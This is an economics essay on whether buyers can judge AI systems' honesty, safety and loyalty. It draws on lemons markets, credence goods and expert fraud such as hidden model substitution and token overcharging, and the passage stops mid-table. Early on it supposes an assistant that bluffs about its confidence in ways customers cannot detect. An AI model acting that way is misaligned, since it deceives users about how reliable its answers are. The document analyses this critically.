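# Informed choice, credence goods and whether customers can judge the AI they buy

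## What must a buyer know for a purchase to count as a vote?

Consumer sovereignty is the principle that production should follow what consumers choose to buy. When customers buy one product instead of its rival, firms make more of what sold, so economists sometimes call a purchase a "dollar vote" for making more of that product. One proposal applies this idea to artificial intelligence. Companies sell access to AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants, and developers can train these systems to flatter users or contradict them, and to refuse risky requests or comply with them. The proposal is to let paying customers choose among these behaviours, on the ground that developers who want revenue will supply what customers reward.

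The economist W. H. Hutt coined the phrase "consumer sovereignty" in 1936, according to the encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty*, which traces much of the idea to Adam Smith. Hutt intended it as an ideal for comparing economic systems, as Desmarais-Tremblay explains in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises often compared buying to voting. He described the market as a daily plebiscite in which every penny spent helps to decide how scarce resources are used. Many of his successors think the comparison is inaccurate as a political metaphor, according to Mises Daily's *The Rothbardian Critique of Consumer Sovereignty*. But it is useful in a way its defenders did not intend, because it shows that a valid ballot reveals little about what a voter wanted if the voter could not tell the candidates apart.

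### The argument in steps

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. People know their own interests better than anyone who might decide for them.
2. They can tell which of the products on offer serves those interests.
3. They can switch to that product.
4. Sellers follow revenue.
5. Therefore purchases will steer AI systems towards behaviour that serves the people who buy them.

Critics have attacked every premise. Tibor Scitovsky is a well-known sceptic about premise 1, and the HET Website lists a 1962 article on the principle of consumer's sovereignty among his major works. In The Wilson Quarterly's *What Do Consumers Really Want?*, the economist Juliet Schor reads his book *The Joyless Economy* as drawing attention to a gap between what people consume and what satisfies them. Premise 3 fails where there is only one serious supplier, or where leaving a supplier costs too much. Premise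 4 fails where a firm has another source of money or another aim.

The argument needs premise 2 even if everything else holds. Suppose that two assistants cost the same and differ only in that one admits when it is unsure and the other bluffs. If customers cannot detect the bluffing, they will choose between the assistants for unrelated reasons, and the sales figures will carry no information about honesty. The result is worse if customers mistake bluffing for competence, because they will prefer the assistant that bluffs. In that case, premise 4 implies that the more closely a developer follows revenue, the more bluffing it will supply.

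### An old condition

The encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty* breaks the usual case for free markets into four steps. The second includes the claim that consumers, being rational, will inform themselves well enough about how to get what they want. This claim rests on a reasonable argument. Finding things out takes time and effort, so a sensible buyer investigates most where a mistake would matter and the facts are easy to find, and she leaves the rest to chance. On this account, a partly ignorant buyer has made no error, because she has learned as much as was worth the effort.

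The entry says this reasoning depends on three conditions. Adequate information must be easy to acquire, competition must be strong enough to drive out inferior brands quickly, and the mistakes buyers make while learning must do only slight damage. Complicated new products violate the first condition. Where repeat sales matter little, competition may even push quality down. Some single transactions, such as a dangerous operation, can ruin a buyer who makes a mistake while still learning. AI systems meet these conditions unevenly. People use them often and many mistakes waste only a minute, which helps buyers learn. But the product is new and complicated, and people can use the same subscription to draft a birthday message or to ask about chest pain, where a mistake could do serious harm.

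In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), Kenneth Arrow compared the medical market with the economist's competitive model, which in its simplest form assumes that buyers can distinguish the qualities of what they buy. If patients could do this, he remarked, licensing doctors would be superfluous at best, since nobody would go to the bad ones. Arrow gave two reasons why patients can't. They do not have the same severe illness often enough to compare treatments, and doctors know far more than they do about what a treatment will do, as both sides are aware. This is an example of information asymmetry, in which one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other does not.

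Arrow distinguished between knowing how a product is made and knowing the consequences of buying it. Producers always understand production better than customers do, but in most markets this is harmless, because customers can judge how useful the product is nearly as well as producers can. Patients, however, lack knowledge of the consequences of buying medical care. Similarly, an AI customer needs to know what is likely to happen if she relies on a model's answers, not how the developer trained it or how many processors it runs on.

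Arrow also argued that buyers of information often cannot value it, because a buyer who knew enough to measure its value would already have the information. The same problem applies to skilled advice and to much of what people ask of an AI system, where the person best placed to grade the answer is often someone who had no reason to ask. But some answers are hard to find and easy to check, like the solution to a crossword clue or a program that either runs or crashes, and a buyer can judge those without being able to produce them.

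Averitt and Lande (1997), in *Consumer Sovereignty*, argued that American antitrust law and consumer protection law serve a single purpose, and that consumers are sovereign only when competition gives them a range of options and they can choose effectively among those options. Antitrust law protects the range of options by forbidding price fixing and anticompetitive mergers, while consumer protection law guards the ability to choose against deception and the withholding of material facts. Failures in that ability occur, as they put it, "inside the consumer's head". Ten competing chatbots would give customers a range of options, but customers could not choose effectively among them if they could not tell which ones deceived them.

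Averitt and Lande think buyers know enough if their choices are right most of the time, so that the market weeds out unsatisfactory products fairly quickly. They do not expect anyone to reason flawlessly or to ignore every half-remembered advertisement. They also allow that the consumer in need of protection may be a corporation buying for its own operations. Their standard is a fair one for customers who buy AI, and it is lenient, because it tolerates a good deal of individual error provided that purchases, taken together, move away from the worse product.

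### What inspection and use reveal

Whether buyers can meet even the lenient standard depends on when they can judge a quality. Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities from experience qualities in 1970, and restated the distinction in *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) with two examples. The style of a dress is a search quality, because a shopper can inspect it before paying. The taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality, because she has to buy the tuna and eat it to find out.

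Buyers have one kind of power over goods they can judge before purchase and another over goods they can judge only by using them. An advertiser who exaggerates the style of a dress gains little, since the customer sees the dress before she pays and trusts the next advertisement less. With tuna, her main control is whether she buys that brand again. Nelson thought the prospect of repeat sales would keep advertisers honest about what a product is for, but not about how good it is. The maker of the least soothing stomach remedy still has every reason to call it the most soothing on the market. Nelson thought buyers of such goods do best to try several brands and stay with the one they like most. This is also a sensible way to choose a chatbot when the qualities that matter show up in use.

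Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the class of credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot reliably judge even after using them. When a mechanic replaces a part, for example, the car runs, but the owner still does not know whether the old part would have lasted another five years. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that the customer still worries after the repair is finished and the bill paid. Nelson's advice to sample several brands and keep the best fails here, because the customer knows only which garage seemed best. A large literature on fraud by expert sellers has followed Darby and Karni's paper. George Akerlof had already modelled, in 1970, how bad products drive out good ones when buyers cannot tell them apart.

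A buyer learns about a car's colour, fuel consumption and risk of brake failure in different ways, so it makes little sense to ask whether the whole car is a search good or an experience good. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) proposed applying these concepts to a good's attributes instead. An AI system should also be assessed attribute by attribute, and three of its attributes need to be defined first.

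*Honesty* means that an AI system does not assert what it has reason to think false and does not mislead the user about its confidence or reasons. Honesty differs from accuracy because an honest system can still be wrong, if everything in its training and the conversation pointed to the wrong answer. A system can also be dishonest while stating a truth, for example by claiming to have looked up an answer it guessed.

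*Safety* means a low probability that the system causes serious harm to its user or to others.

*Loyalty* means that the system acts for the user and does not act for its provider, an advertiser or anyone else without disclosing it. The provider is the company that sells access to the system, whether or not it built the underlying model. A hotel recommendation that the hotel secretly paid for breaches loyalty in this sense, but an advertisement with a label does not.

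For an ordinary customer without special expertise, the attributes sort roughly like this:

| Attribute of the AI system | What the buyer would have to do to judge it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Listed price | Read the price list | Search |
| Speed | Time a few requests during a free trial | Search |
| Style of the answers | Read some sample answers | Search |
| Whether code passes the buyer's own tests | Commission the code and run the tests | Experience |
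| Truth on questions the user cannot check | Find an independent expert, or wait for events that may never settle the matter | Credence |
| Rare failures | Observe far more use than one buyer will ever have | Credence |
| Whom the system favours | Compare its advice with what a disinterested adviser would have given | Credence |

Attributes can move between categories. A free trial turns many experience attributes into search attributes, and a buyer with enough money can have almost anything checked. Still, a customer comparing two subscriptions over a weekend learns mostly about the top four rows, while honesty, safety and loyalty depend mostly on the bottom three. Honesty is harder to judge than its row suggests, because a user who later discovers that an answer was false learns something about the system's accuracy, but not whether it had reason to think the answer was false when it gave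 it.

The class of an attribute also depends on who is buying and for what task. A programmer asks a model for a function that sorts customer records by date. She runs it against her tests, sees within seconds that it mishandles leap years, and tries a rival model. For her, correctness is an experience attribute, and repeat purchase works as Nelson described. A patient using the same model at the same price asks whether a new tablet is safe to take alongside an old one, and the model replies that it is. He takes both and feels fine, but he would probably feel fine even if the answer was wrong and the dangerous interaction affects one person in several hundred. If he feels ill, the cause could easily be the illness he takes the tablets for. For him, correctness is a credence attribute.

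Whether buyers can judge an answer depends on whether they have the knowledge or tests to check it, not on how clever they are. A pharmacist could have graded the patient's answer at a glance. The programmer, like the patient, can't tell whether her function contains a security flaw that none of her tests looks for. One subscription can thus produce informed votes on some of its attributes and uninformed votes on others, and the monthly payment does not separate them.

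### Problems that information would not cure

Two other defects in the dollar-vote argument resemble ignorance and need different remedies.

The person who pays for an AI system may not be the one who uses it. When an employer chooses an assistant for its staff, or a school for its pupils, the daily users may know exactly what is wrong with it, but they don't decide whether to buy it. Advertising also separates users from payers. The encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty* describes a television viewer who believes that he votes for programmes by watching them. The sponsor pays for the programmes and responds to sales of its own product, so the viewer's influence is much less direct than he supposes. Users of a free chatbot funded by advertising are in a similar position, because the revenue comes from advertisers however well the users can judge the chatbot's quality.

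A purchase may also harm people who bought nothing. Arrow's example is contagion. Someone who declines a vaccination has presumably weighed the risk to his own health, but he also endangers others, who have no part in the decision. In an ideal price system, he would pay them for the danger, or they would pay him to have the injection. Similarly, an AI customer who wants convincing fake reviews, and can judge very well which model writes them best, casts a fully informed vote for harm to others. Arrow thought that prices for such effects could not work in practice and that approaching the ideal would take collective intervention, by subsidy, tax or compulsion.

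## How does hidden quality spoil a market?

When buyers cannot see a quality, sellers have less reason to offer it. A firm that spends money making its chatbot more honest has to recover the cost from customers who see no difference between the chatbot and a cheaper rival. The best-known model of this problem concerns used cars, and in its simplest version the market disappears.

### Akerlof's used cars

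In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) chose used cars as his example because they are easy to picture, and he did not claim to describe the trade realistically. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. The buyer of a new car does not know at first whether it is a lemon. After driving it for some time he has a good idea, but a stranger thinking of buying it from him does not. Since strangers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, both sell at the same price.

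In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values his car at its quality, while buyers value it at 1.5 times that. A car of quality 1.2 is therefore worth 1.2 to its owner and 1.8 to a buyer, and both would gain from a sale at 1.5. If everyone could see quality and buyers had enough money, every car would be sold.

Now suppose that only the owners know the quality. At a price p, an owner sells if his car is worth no more than p to him, so the cars on offer have qualities between 0 and p. Their average quality is p/2, and a buyer values the average car at

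1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p.

At any price p up to 2, the buyer would be paying p for a car worth, on average, three quarters of p to him. At a price above 2, every owner would sell, but the average car would be worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So no trade takes place at any price.

A price of 1.5 seems fair at first, because the average car is worth that much to a buyer. But at 1.5 the owners of the best quarter of the cars won't sell. The average quality of the rest is 0.75, so buyers will pay only 1.125. At that price more owners withdraw, buyers lower their offer to about 0.84, and the price keeps falling by a quarter each round, toward zero. Economists call this process, in which bad products drive out good ones, adverse selection.

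Nobody in the example has to lie, but Akerlof also used it to quantify the harm done by dishonesty. If buyers could see quality, the average car would gain half a unit of value when its owner sold it. Akerlof argued that the harm done by people who pass off bad goods as good ones includes this lost trade as well as the money that cheated customers lose.

He saw the same process in health insurance, where the buyer knows more than the seller. When an insurer raises its premium, a larger share of the people who still want to buy expect to be ill, so the premium is too low again. In a 1956 American survey, hospital insurance covered 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31 percent of those over 65. Adverse selection probably does not explain the whole drop, because many people had group insurance through an employer and would have lost it when they left work.

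Total collapse depends on the numbers Akerlof chose. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners did, every car could sell even though its quality was hidden. The market would also recover if something kept the worst cars out. If qualities ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 2, every owner would sell at a price of 2, and trade would go ahead because the average car would be worth 2.25 to a buyer.

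The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written when Akerlof shared the Nobel prize in economics, gives a simpler version with only two grades of car. Suppose a good car is worth 10 to its owner and 12 to a buyer, and a lemon is worth 4 to its owner and 6 to a buyer. If half the cars are lemons and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most 9 for any car. Owners of good cars want at least 10, so they don't sell, and only lemons are sold, at between 4 and 6. If only a quarter of the cars are lemons, buyers will pay up to 10.5 and good cars can sell too. Good cars stop selling once lemons make up more than a third of the cars.

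This version fits most real markets better, because trade continues after the good products have gone. Hidden quality can also do less damage. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) gives an example in which a seller knows whether his item has quality 1 or 2, while the buyer knows only that the two are equally likely. The seller names the price. They still achieve two-thirds of the gains they could have had if both had known the quality.

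### How AI differs from used cars

An AI provider has much more control over the quality of what it sells than the owner of a used car does. It decides how long to test a model, whether to train it to admit uncertainty, and which model answers a given request. When buyers cannot observe quality, a seller is tempted to lower it, a problem called moral hazard. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) describes a provider that sends each of a client's tasks either to a good, costly model or to a weaker, cheap one. The cheap model sometimes succeeds and the costly one sometimes fails, so a client who gets a bad result cannot tell whether it was bad luck or the provider was saving money. The client may not even notice a bad result, since a weaker model's answer still looks plausible for many tasks, as *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out.

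Moral hazard further weakens the idea that purchases are votes. In Akerlof's market the good cars already exist, and better information would bring them back on sale at once. But if providers never build a more honest assistant, newly informed customers can't buy one until some firm has invested in making it.

Another difference is that every used car has its own history, while a provider may serve the same model to all its customers. This should help buyers, because a careful test by one competent customer can inform all the others. But each customer would rather someone else paid for the test, and a flaw that nobody finds reaches all of them. If a provider sends different requests to different models, one customer's test is also a poor guide to the service another customer gets.

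Akerlof noticed that when buyers judge a product by the average of its group, most of the reward for one seller's good quality goes to the whole group. A chatbot provider may face this problem if customers have an opinion about chatbots in general but cannot tell which ones are honest. Making its own chatbot more honest would slightly improve the reputation of every chatbot, including its rivals', but the provider would bear the whole cost.

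A car owner learns about his car by driving it, but a customer who has used an assistant for a year may know no more about whether it bluffs than she did on the first day, because honesty is a credence attribute for most of her questions. The provider may not know either. In Akerlof's model, this shared ignorance doesn't prevent trade, because when buyers and sellers have the same estimate of each car's quality, the price reflects that estimate and the cars sell. Shared ignorance is more harmful when a seller can choose how much to learn, since a provider that cannot charge more for a safer system has little commercial reason to find out how safe its system is.

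### Two providers and a share of informed buyers

In *AI as a Credence Good*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) model two competing AI providers that each choose whether to offer a reliable or an unreliable system. Reliability is worth v to a customer, but it slows the system, and the delay reduces the system's value to the customer by d. Reliability also adds c to the provider's cost of serving each customer. A reliable provider can publish a truthful certificate of its quality, but only a share of customers, λ (lambda), can understand it. The others notice the delay and give the provider no credit for reliability.

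Customers also differ in which provider suits them for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a familiar interface. The number t measures how strong these attachments are. When both firms are unreliable, each charges t, serves half the customers and earns t/2.

If one firm becomes reliable, customers on average perceive an advantage of λv − d in its product. After both firms have set their best prices, the reliable firm earns

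(3t + λv − d − c)² / 18t

before it pays any fixed cost of developing the better system. Suppose that reliability is worth 10, the delay costs 2, the added cost per customer is 3 and t is 2. Suppose also that firms cannot spend more on certification to increase the share of customers who understand it. With both firms unreliable, each earns 1. If one becomes reliable, the results depend on λ as follows.

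| Share who understand (λ) | Reliable firm's price | Unreliable firm's price | Reliable firm's market share | Reliable firm's profit before fixed cost | Unreliable firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.33 | 2.67 | 33% | 0.44 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 2.25 | 0.25 |

When 30 percent of customers understand the certificate, the firm that improves its product cuts its own profit by more than half, and its rival's profit rises. When 80 percent understand, it more than doubles its profit. It breaks even when its profit equals t/2, which happens when λv = d + c. The threshold is therefore

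λ = (d + c)/v = (2 + 3)/10 = 0.5.

At that point the average advantage customers perceive, after subtracting the delay, just covers the extra cost of serving them. But in every row, each customer who gets the reliable system actually gains 10, loses 2 in delay and costs 3 more to serve, a net benefit of 5 whether or not she understood the certificate.

This difference between real and perceived benefit produces what Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap. At some fixed costs of development, both firms stay unreliable even though customers and firms together would be better off if one became reliable. With λ at 0.3, a third of customers would use the reliable system, and their net benefits would total 1.67. About 0.06 of this is lost because some of them would leave a provider that otherwise suited them better. Developing the system would therefore be worthwhile at any fixed cost up to about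 1.61, but no firm would do it even if development cost nothing.

With λ at 0.8, a firm will pay a fixed cost of up to 1.25, so a system that costs 1 to develop now gets built. The trap now applies to more expensive projects, with fixed costs between 1.25 and about 3.63. Zhang and colleagues attribute the trap to customers' limited understanding, but this can't be the whole explanation. Even if all customers understood the certificate, the same formulas would give a trap for fixed costs between about 2.36 and 4.24, because competition prevents a firm from collecting the whole benefit its customers receive. Better information would make more of the reliable systems profitable, but not all the worthwhile ones.

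The model also averages customers' valuations, so it understates how well premium products can do. At λ = 0.3, it assumes every customer values reliability at 3, when in fact 30 percent value it at 10 and the rest at nothing. Suppose the reliable firm charged 8 while its rival charged 2. Every informed customer would still find the reliable product at least as good a deal, so the firm would earn 5 on each of them, or 1.5 in all, up from 1 before. The informed 30 percent could thus get a reliable system at a high price while the other 70 percent kept using the unreliable one.

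Zhang and colleagues present no data and leave out how a firm's reputation grows over time. Their model is useful mainly because it shows the importance of the share of buyers who can act on a truthful certificate. If that share is small, the certificate changes little, and the share needed for it to make a difference is larger when reliability is slow or expensive to provide.

### An experiment with AI lemons

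*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose among AI systems of uncertain quality. Its 330 participants, recruited online, each had three tasks of ten rounds: judging whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. In each round they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A right answer earned 30 coins, so a perfect task was worth 300.

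Good systems were right 90 percent of the time. Lemons were right 15 percent of the time in the researchers' payoff calculations, which is far worse than guessing. The pool contained three, six or nine lemons, and participants knew that this number stayed the same but not what it was. Some saw only the systems' names. Others also saw a label with each system's test accuracy, which was only partly informative because a third of the lemons also had a high score. Combining the two kinds of disclosure with the three numbers of lemons made six groups of 50 people. A seventh group of 30 faced nine lemons but had enough information to identify the one good system with certainty.

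The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55 percent of the time. Against that baseline, picking a system blindly made sense only when the pool held three lemons, while picking one with a high accuracy score made sense when it held three or six.

| Lemons among ten systems | Chance that a blind pick is right | Chance that a pick with a high score is right | Decisions delegated, with and without labels together | Extra coins per task with labels |
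|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | about 60% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | about 48% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | about 33% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

People delegated less when lemons were more common, but they adjusted too little. With three lemons, they used the AI systems less than they should have, and with nine, they still delegated about a third of their decisions to a pool that was usually wrong. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and they hardly corrected these errors over thirty rounds of practice.

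The accuracy labels had no detectable effect on how often people delegated, but they helped those who delegated to choose better systems. With six lemons, this made up for most of the earnings lost to the extra lemons. Participants with six lemons and labels earned about 14 coins less per task than those with three lemons and no labels, while those with six lemons and no labels earned about 39 less. But with nine lemons, most of the high-scoring systems were lemons, and the labels helped little.

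Fully informed participants earned 91 coins more per task than people who faced the same nine lemons with no information. But they delegated only about 58 percent of their decisions, even though they could always find a system that was right 90 percent of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the whole experiment, around a fifth of what they would have earned by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI, but they did not test these explanations. The group was small, but its choices suggest that customers won't necessarily buy the better product as soon as they can recognise it.

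The experiment tests a market for lemons in Akerlof's sense, not a market for credence goods, because participants learned after every round whether the answer they had used was right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a legal deadline or a drug often gets no such feedback, and even with it the participants learned little. Real customers can find a good system and stay with it, at least for qualities that show up in use, but participants could not because the researchers replaced the pool of systems after every round. Prices and sellers were also fixed, so the results show how buyers react to lemons but not whether good providers would leave the market.

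### If AI is a market for lemons, why are sales growing?

*Information asymmetry, adverse selection, and large language models* (2024), a post on an economics blog, applied Akerlof's argument to chatbots and predicted that firms with good models, which cost more to train and run, would leave the market. This has not happened in any simple form. Demand for AI services is growing, and developers sell expensive models alongside cheap ones. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that customers know what they are getting.

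Customers probably know a good deal about the attributes they can see. Suppose an assistant's visible skills are worth 30 a month to a customer this year and 60 next year. Greater honesty would be worth another 10 to her and cost the provider 4. If she can't detect it, she won't pay extra for it, and a provider that follows revenue won't supply it. Sales may still double as the visible skills improve, while she misses a net benefit of 6 every month. Sales are also a poor guide to hidden quality in the model of Zhang and colleagues, where every customer always buys from one firm or the other, so total sales are the same inside the quality trap as outside it.

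Other industries have sold misrepresented products on a large scale. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) cites carmakers that falsified emissions data and a tobacco industry that manipulated scientific studies and advertising for decades. Tobacco is the closer comparison, because the hidden harm fell on the customers themselves. Many drivers might have bought the same car even if they had known its true emissions, since other people breathe most of the fumes.

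The market's growth is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the lemons argument. Competition over visible skills may also improve some hidden qualities. A model that gets better at writing programs that users can test may also become more accurate on questions they cannot check. But such competition gives providers no reason to supply qualities that cost extra and go unnoticed, or that make a product look worse, as admitting uncertainty can.

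### Warranties and brands

The used-car market, Akerlof's own example, has not collapsed either. The worldwide trade is worth more than a trillion dollars a year, and dealers sell many of the cars with warranties or as "certified". Akerlof anticipated such remedies and discussed several institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences likewise treats professional dealers' guarantees as a response to hidden quality. The trade's survival shows that hidden quality need not destroy a market, but it doesn't prove that warranties saved this one, since buyers can also have a car inspected.

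A warranty can signal quality as well as compensate the buyer, because it costs the seller of a lemon more than the seller of a good car. Michael Spence, who shared the prize with Akerlof, showed that a costly signal can separate good sellers from bad ones only if it is sufficiently cheaper for the good ones. Suppose a repair costs 1,000, and a good car breaks down during the warranty period one time in ten and a lemon six times in ten. The warranty then costs the seller of a good car 100 on average and the seller of a lemon 600. If buyers pay 400 more for a car with a warranty, only sellers of good cars will offer one, so buyers can trust it as a sign of quality.

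The warranty works because a driver notices when her car breaks down. Suppose instead that an AI provider promises to pay 1,000 for every serious error, that errors are as likely as breakdowns were for the cars, and that customers detect only one error in five. The promise now costs the better provider 20 on average and the worse one 120. If it brings in an extra 400, both will make it, so it won't help customers tell them apart. With these numbers, the promise distinguishes the two providers only if customers detect more than two-thirds of the errors. Free trials have a similar weakness. As *Information asymmetry, adverse selection, and large language models* observes, providers of poor models can offer trials too, because a trial cannot reveal a quality that customers can't judge by using the model.

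Akerlof argued that brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by withholding the repeat purchases that Nelson described. He noted that chain restaurants in America tended to be on the highways between cities, where few customers were local and most had only the brand to judge a restaurant by. Brands also give AI providers something to lose, but this is less true of the many small firms that now sell access to models, and customers can retaliate only over faults they discover.

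## What happens when the seller decides what the buyer needs?

The buyer of a used car knows less about it than the owner, but he knows that he wants a car. A driver whose car won't start is in a weaker position because he relies on a mechanic to tell him whether it needs oil or a new engine. The same mechanic then sells him the repair. A doctor who treats the illnesses she diagnoses also has both roles, and so does an AI service that decides how much work a question needs.

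Drivers are sometimes advised to ask for the old part back when a mechanic replaces one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer use this advice to separate the question of whether the mechanic did the work he billed for from the question of whether the work was necessary. The old part is evidence that he did the work, but most customers don't understand engines well enough to tell from it whether the work was necessary.

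### Three kinds of fraud

An expert can cheat in three ways. *Undertreatment* means supplying less than the buyer needs, as when a mechanic tops up the oil in a car that needs a new engine. *Overtreatment* means supplying more, as when the mechanic puts a new engine in a car that only needed oil. *Overcharging* means billing for more than they supplied, as when the mechanic adds oil and charges for an engine.

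In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a car has a small or a big problem and gets a cheap or an expensive repair. In three of the four combinations, the car runs afterwards and the driver is satisfied. He finds out he got the wrong repair only if the problem was big and the repair was cheap.

The fraud a seller prefers depends on what the customer can check. Suppose a garage's customers pay only if the car runs, but cannot see what work was done. The garage gains most by doing the cheapest repair that works and charging for the expensive one. Fitting an unnecessary engine would only add to its costs, because it can charge for one anyway. If customers start asking for their old parts, the garage can no longer bill for work it did not do. It may then fit unnecessary engines instead, provided it earns more from an engine than from the cheaper repair.

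In the short run, overcharging only moves money from the customer to the seller, while the other two frauds waste resources. Dulleck and Kerschbamer add that overcharging also causes waste in the long run if people who remember high bills put off repairs and medical check-ups.

### The same frauds in an AI service

Each kind of fraud has a counterpart in AI. Many AI providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the customer may pay for those tokens without seeing them.

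| Fraud | At a garage | In an AI service | What the customer may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | Oil for a car that needs an engine | Too weak a model, or too little reasoning, for a hard question | A worse answer, if she can judge it |
| Overtreatment | An engine for a car that needs oil | Needlessly long reasoning on an easy question | A longer wait and a higher bill |
| Overcharging | A bill for an engine the garage never fitted | A bill for tokens the model never produced, or for a better model than the one that ran | A higher bill |

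The way a provider charges affects which kind of fraud is profitable. A provider that profits on every token earns more from longer reasoning. If it charges a flat monthly fee instead, each extra token adds cost but no revenue, so it is tempted to undertreat. Similarly, Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that the fixed part of a taxi fare gives drivers a reason to serve many passengers instead of taking each one the long way round.

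Undertreatment is easier to hide in AI than at a garage, because a weak AI model's answer often looks plausible. In the credence goods model, undertreatment is the only kind of wrong treatment that the car owner always discovers, but an AI user may miss it.

But the comparison with mechanics fails when the provider doesn't diagnose what the buyer needs. A programmer who buys access to a named model chooses the model herself, and often the amount of reasoning too. If she picks a stronger model than she needs, she has overtreated herself, and nobody has deceived her. Her main worry is whether she is getting the model she ordered.

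In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out that economists use the term "credence good" for two problems. One is the driver's problem of not knowing what he needs. The other is the problem of a shopper who knows she wants organic food but cannot tell whether what she bought is organic. The programmer's problem resembles the shopper's, and researchers have begun to measure how often providers substitute one model for another.

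Automatic routing makes AI services resemble garages again, because the provider diagnoses what each request needs, then supplies it and bears the cost. A router is a program that estimates how hard a request is and sends it to a stronger or weaker model, or allows it more or less reasoning. A router that matches each request to the model it needs benefits everyone, because easy questions don't need expensive models. But a customer cannot easily distinguish it from a router that the provider has tuned to save money. The expert in the economic model always diagnoses correctly, but routers make mistakes, so a hard question may go to a weak model even when the provider doesn't intend to cheat.

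### When prices can keep experts honest

Experts who know more than their customers do not necessarily cheat them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the market prevents cheating at no cost when three conditions hold.

1. Customers are alike. They have the same chance of a big problem and place the same value on a solution.
2. Customers stay with the expert who made the diagnosis, because going elsewhere would cost too much.
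3. Either *verifiability* or *liability* holds. With verifiability, the customer can see which treatment he received, though not whether it was the right one, so the seller cannot bill for a different treatment. With liability, the seller must solve the problem, so undertreatment is impossible.

A standard example shows how the third condition works. Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one and does not know which she has. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. The expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while the cheap one costs the seller 2 and solves only the small problem. Sellers post whole-number prices for both treatments before buyers choose. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6, and a seller without customers gets nothing.

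| Rule | Price for small treatment | Price for big treatment | What the seller does | Buyer expects | Seller expects | Total for four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Irrelevant | 3 | Always treats cheaply and charges the big price | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | 3 | 7 | Treats and charges honestly | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | Irrelevant | 5 | Solves every problem and charges the big price | 5 | 1 | 24 |

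With no rule, a selfish seller always supplies the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. A buyer who expects this has a 50% chance of receiving 10, so entering the market is worth 5 minus the higher price to her. At a price of 3 she expects 2, which beats staying out, but at 4 she would expect only 1. Sellers won't go below 3, because at a price of 2 they earn nothing. A buyer and seller together gain 3, so four pairs gain 12.

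Under verifiability, the seller prefers whichever treatment has the larger markup, the difference between its price and its cost. At prices of 3 and 7, both markups are 1, so the seller gains nothing by choosing the wrong treatment. By assumption, an indifferent seller acts honestly. The buyer pays 5 on average for a solution worth 10.

If the price of the expensive treatment were cut from 7 to 6, the seller would make no profit on it but would still make 1 on the cheap treatment. He would then supply the cheap treatment to everyone, and the buyer's expected gain would fall from 5 to 2. Buyers therefore have to look at markups as well as prices.

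Under liability, the seller must solve every problem, which costs him 4 on average, and competition brings his price down to 5. He overcharges buyers with small problems, but buyers know this in advance and still expect to gain 5 each. Under either rule, each buyer and seller together gain 6, twice as much as without a rule, because buyers with big problems now get them solved.

A flat subscription fee resembles the single price of the liability case, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer use to explain why some health organisations charge members a fixed amount. Such an organisation has a reason to look for the cheapest treatment that works, but only if something prevents it from supplying a cheaper one that doesn't. Otherwise, it can make more money by undertreating its members.

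With equal markups, a service that charges by use would make the same profit on a short answer as on a long one. It could do this by charging a fixed fee for each request plus the exact cost of computing it. But buyers have to know the seller's costs to recognise equal markups, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer call it a very strong assumption that they do. Few AI customers know what a request costs the provider.

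The other two conditions also fit AI imperfectly. Customers differ greatly in how hard their questions are. In the model, a monopolist facing such differences may sell careful diagnosis at a high price to people who probably have small problems, and sell everyone else the expensive treatment at a bargain price, without diagnosis. Some of those who buy without diagnosis then get more treatment than they need.

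AI customers can also leave after a diagnosis more easily than a driver whose engine has been taken apart, since asking a second chatbot takes a minute. When sellers are liable, though, second opinions can create waste. A seller who charges one price for everything loses customers with small problems to a rival who treats only those, and some customers end up paying for two diagnoses. This waste is probably small for AI services because a second answer costs so little.

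### What people did in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory with 936 students, using the same treatment costs and values. The students played sixteen rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers. The researchers varied whether liability and verifiability held, whether buyers could choose among sellers, and whether they could recognise a seller they had met before. Unlike in the example above, sellers without customers also received 1.6.

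The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade each market achieved, beyond what everyone would have earned by staying out.

| Rule | Random pairs | Random pairs, recognisable sellers | Choice of four sellers | Choice of four recognisable sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
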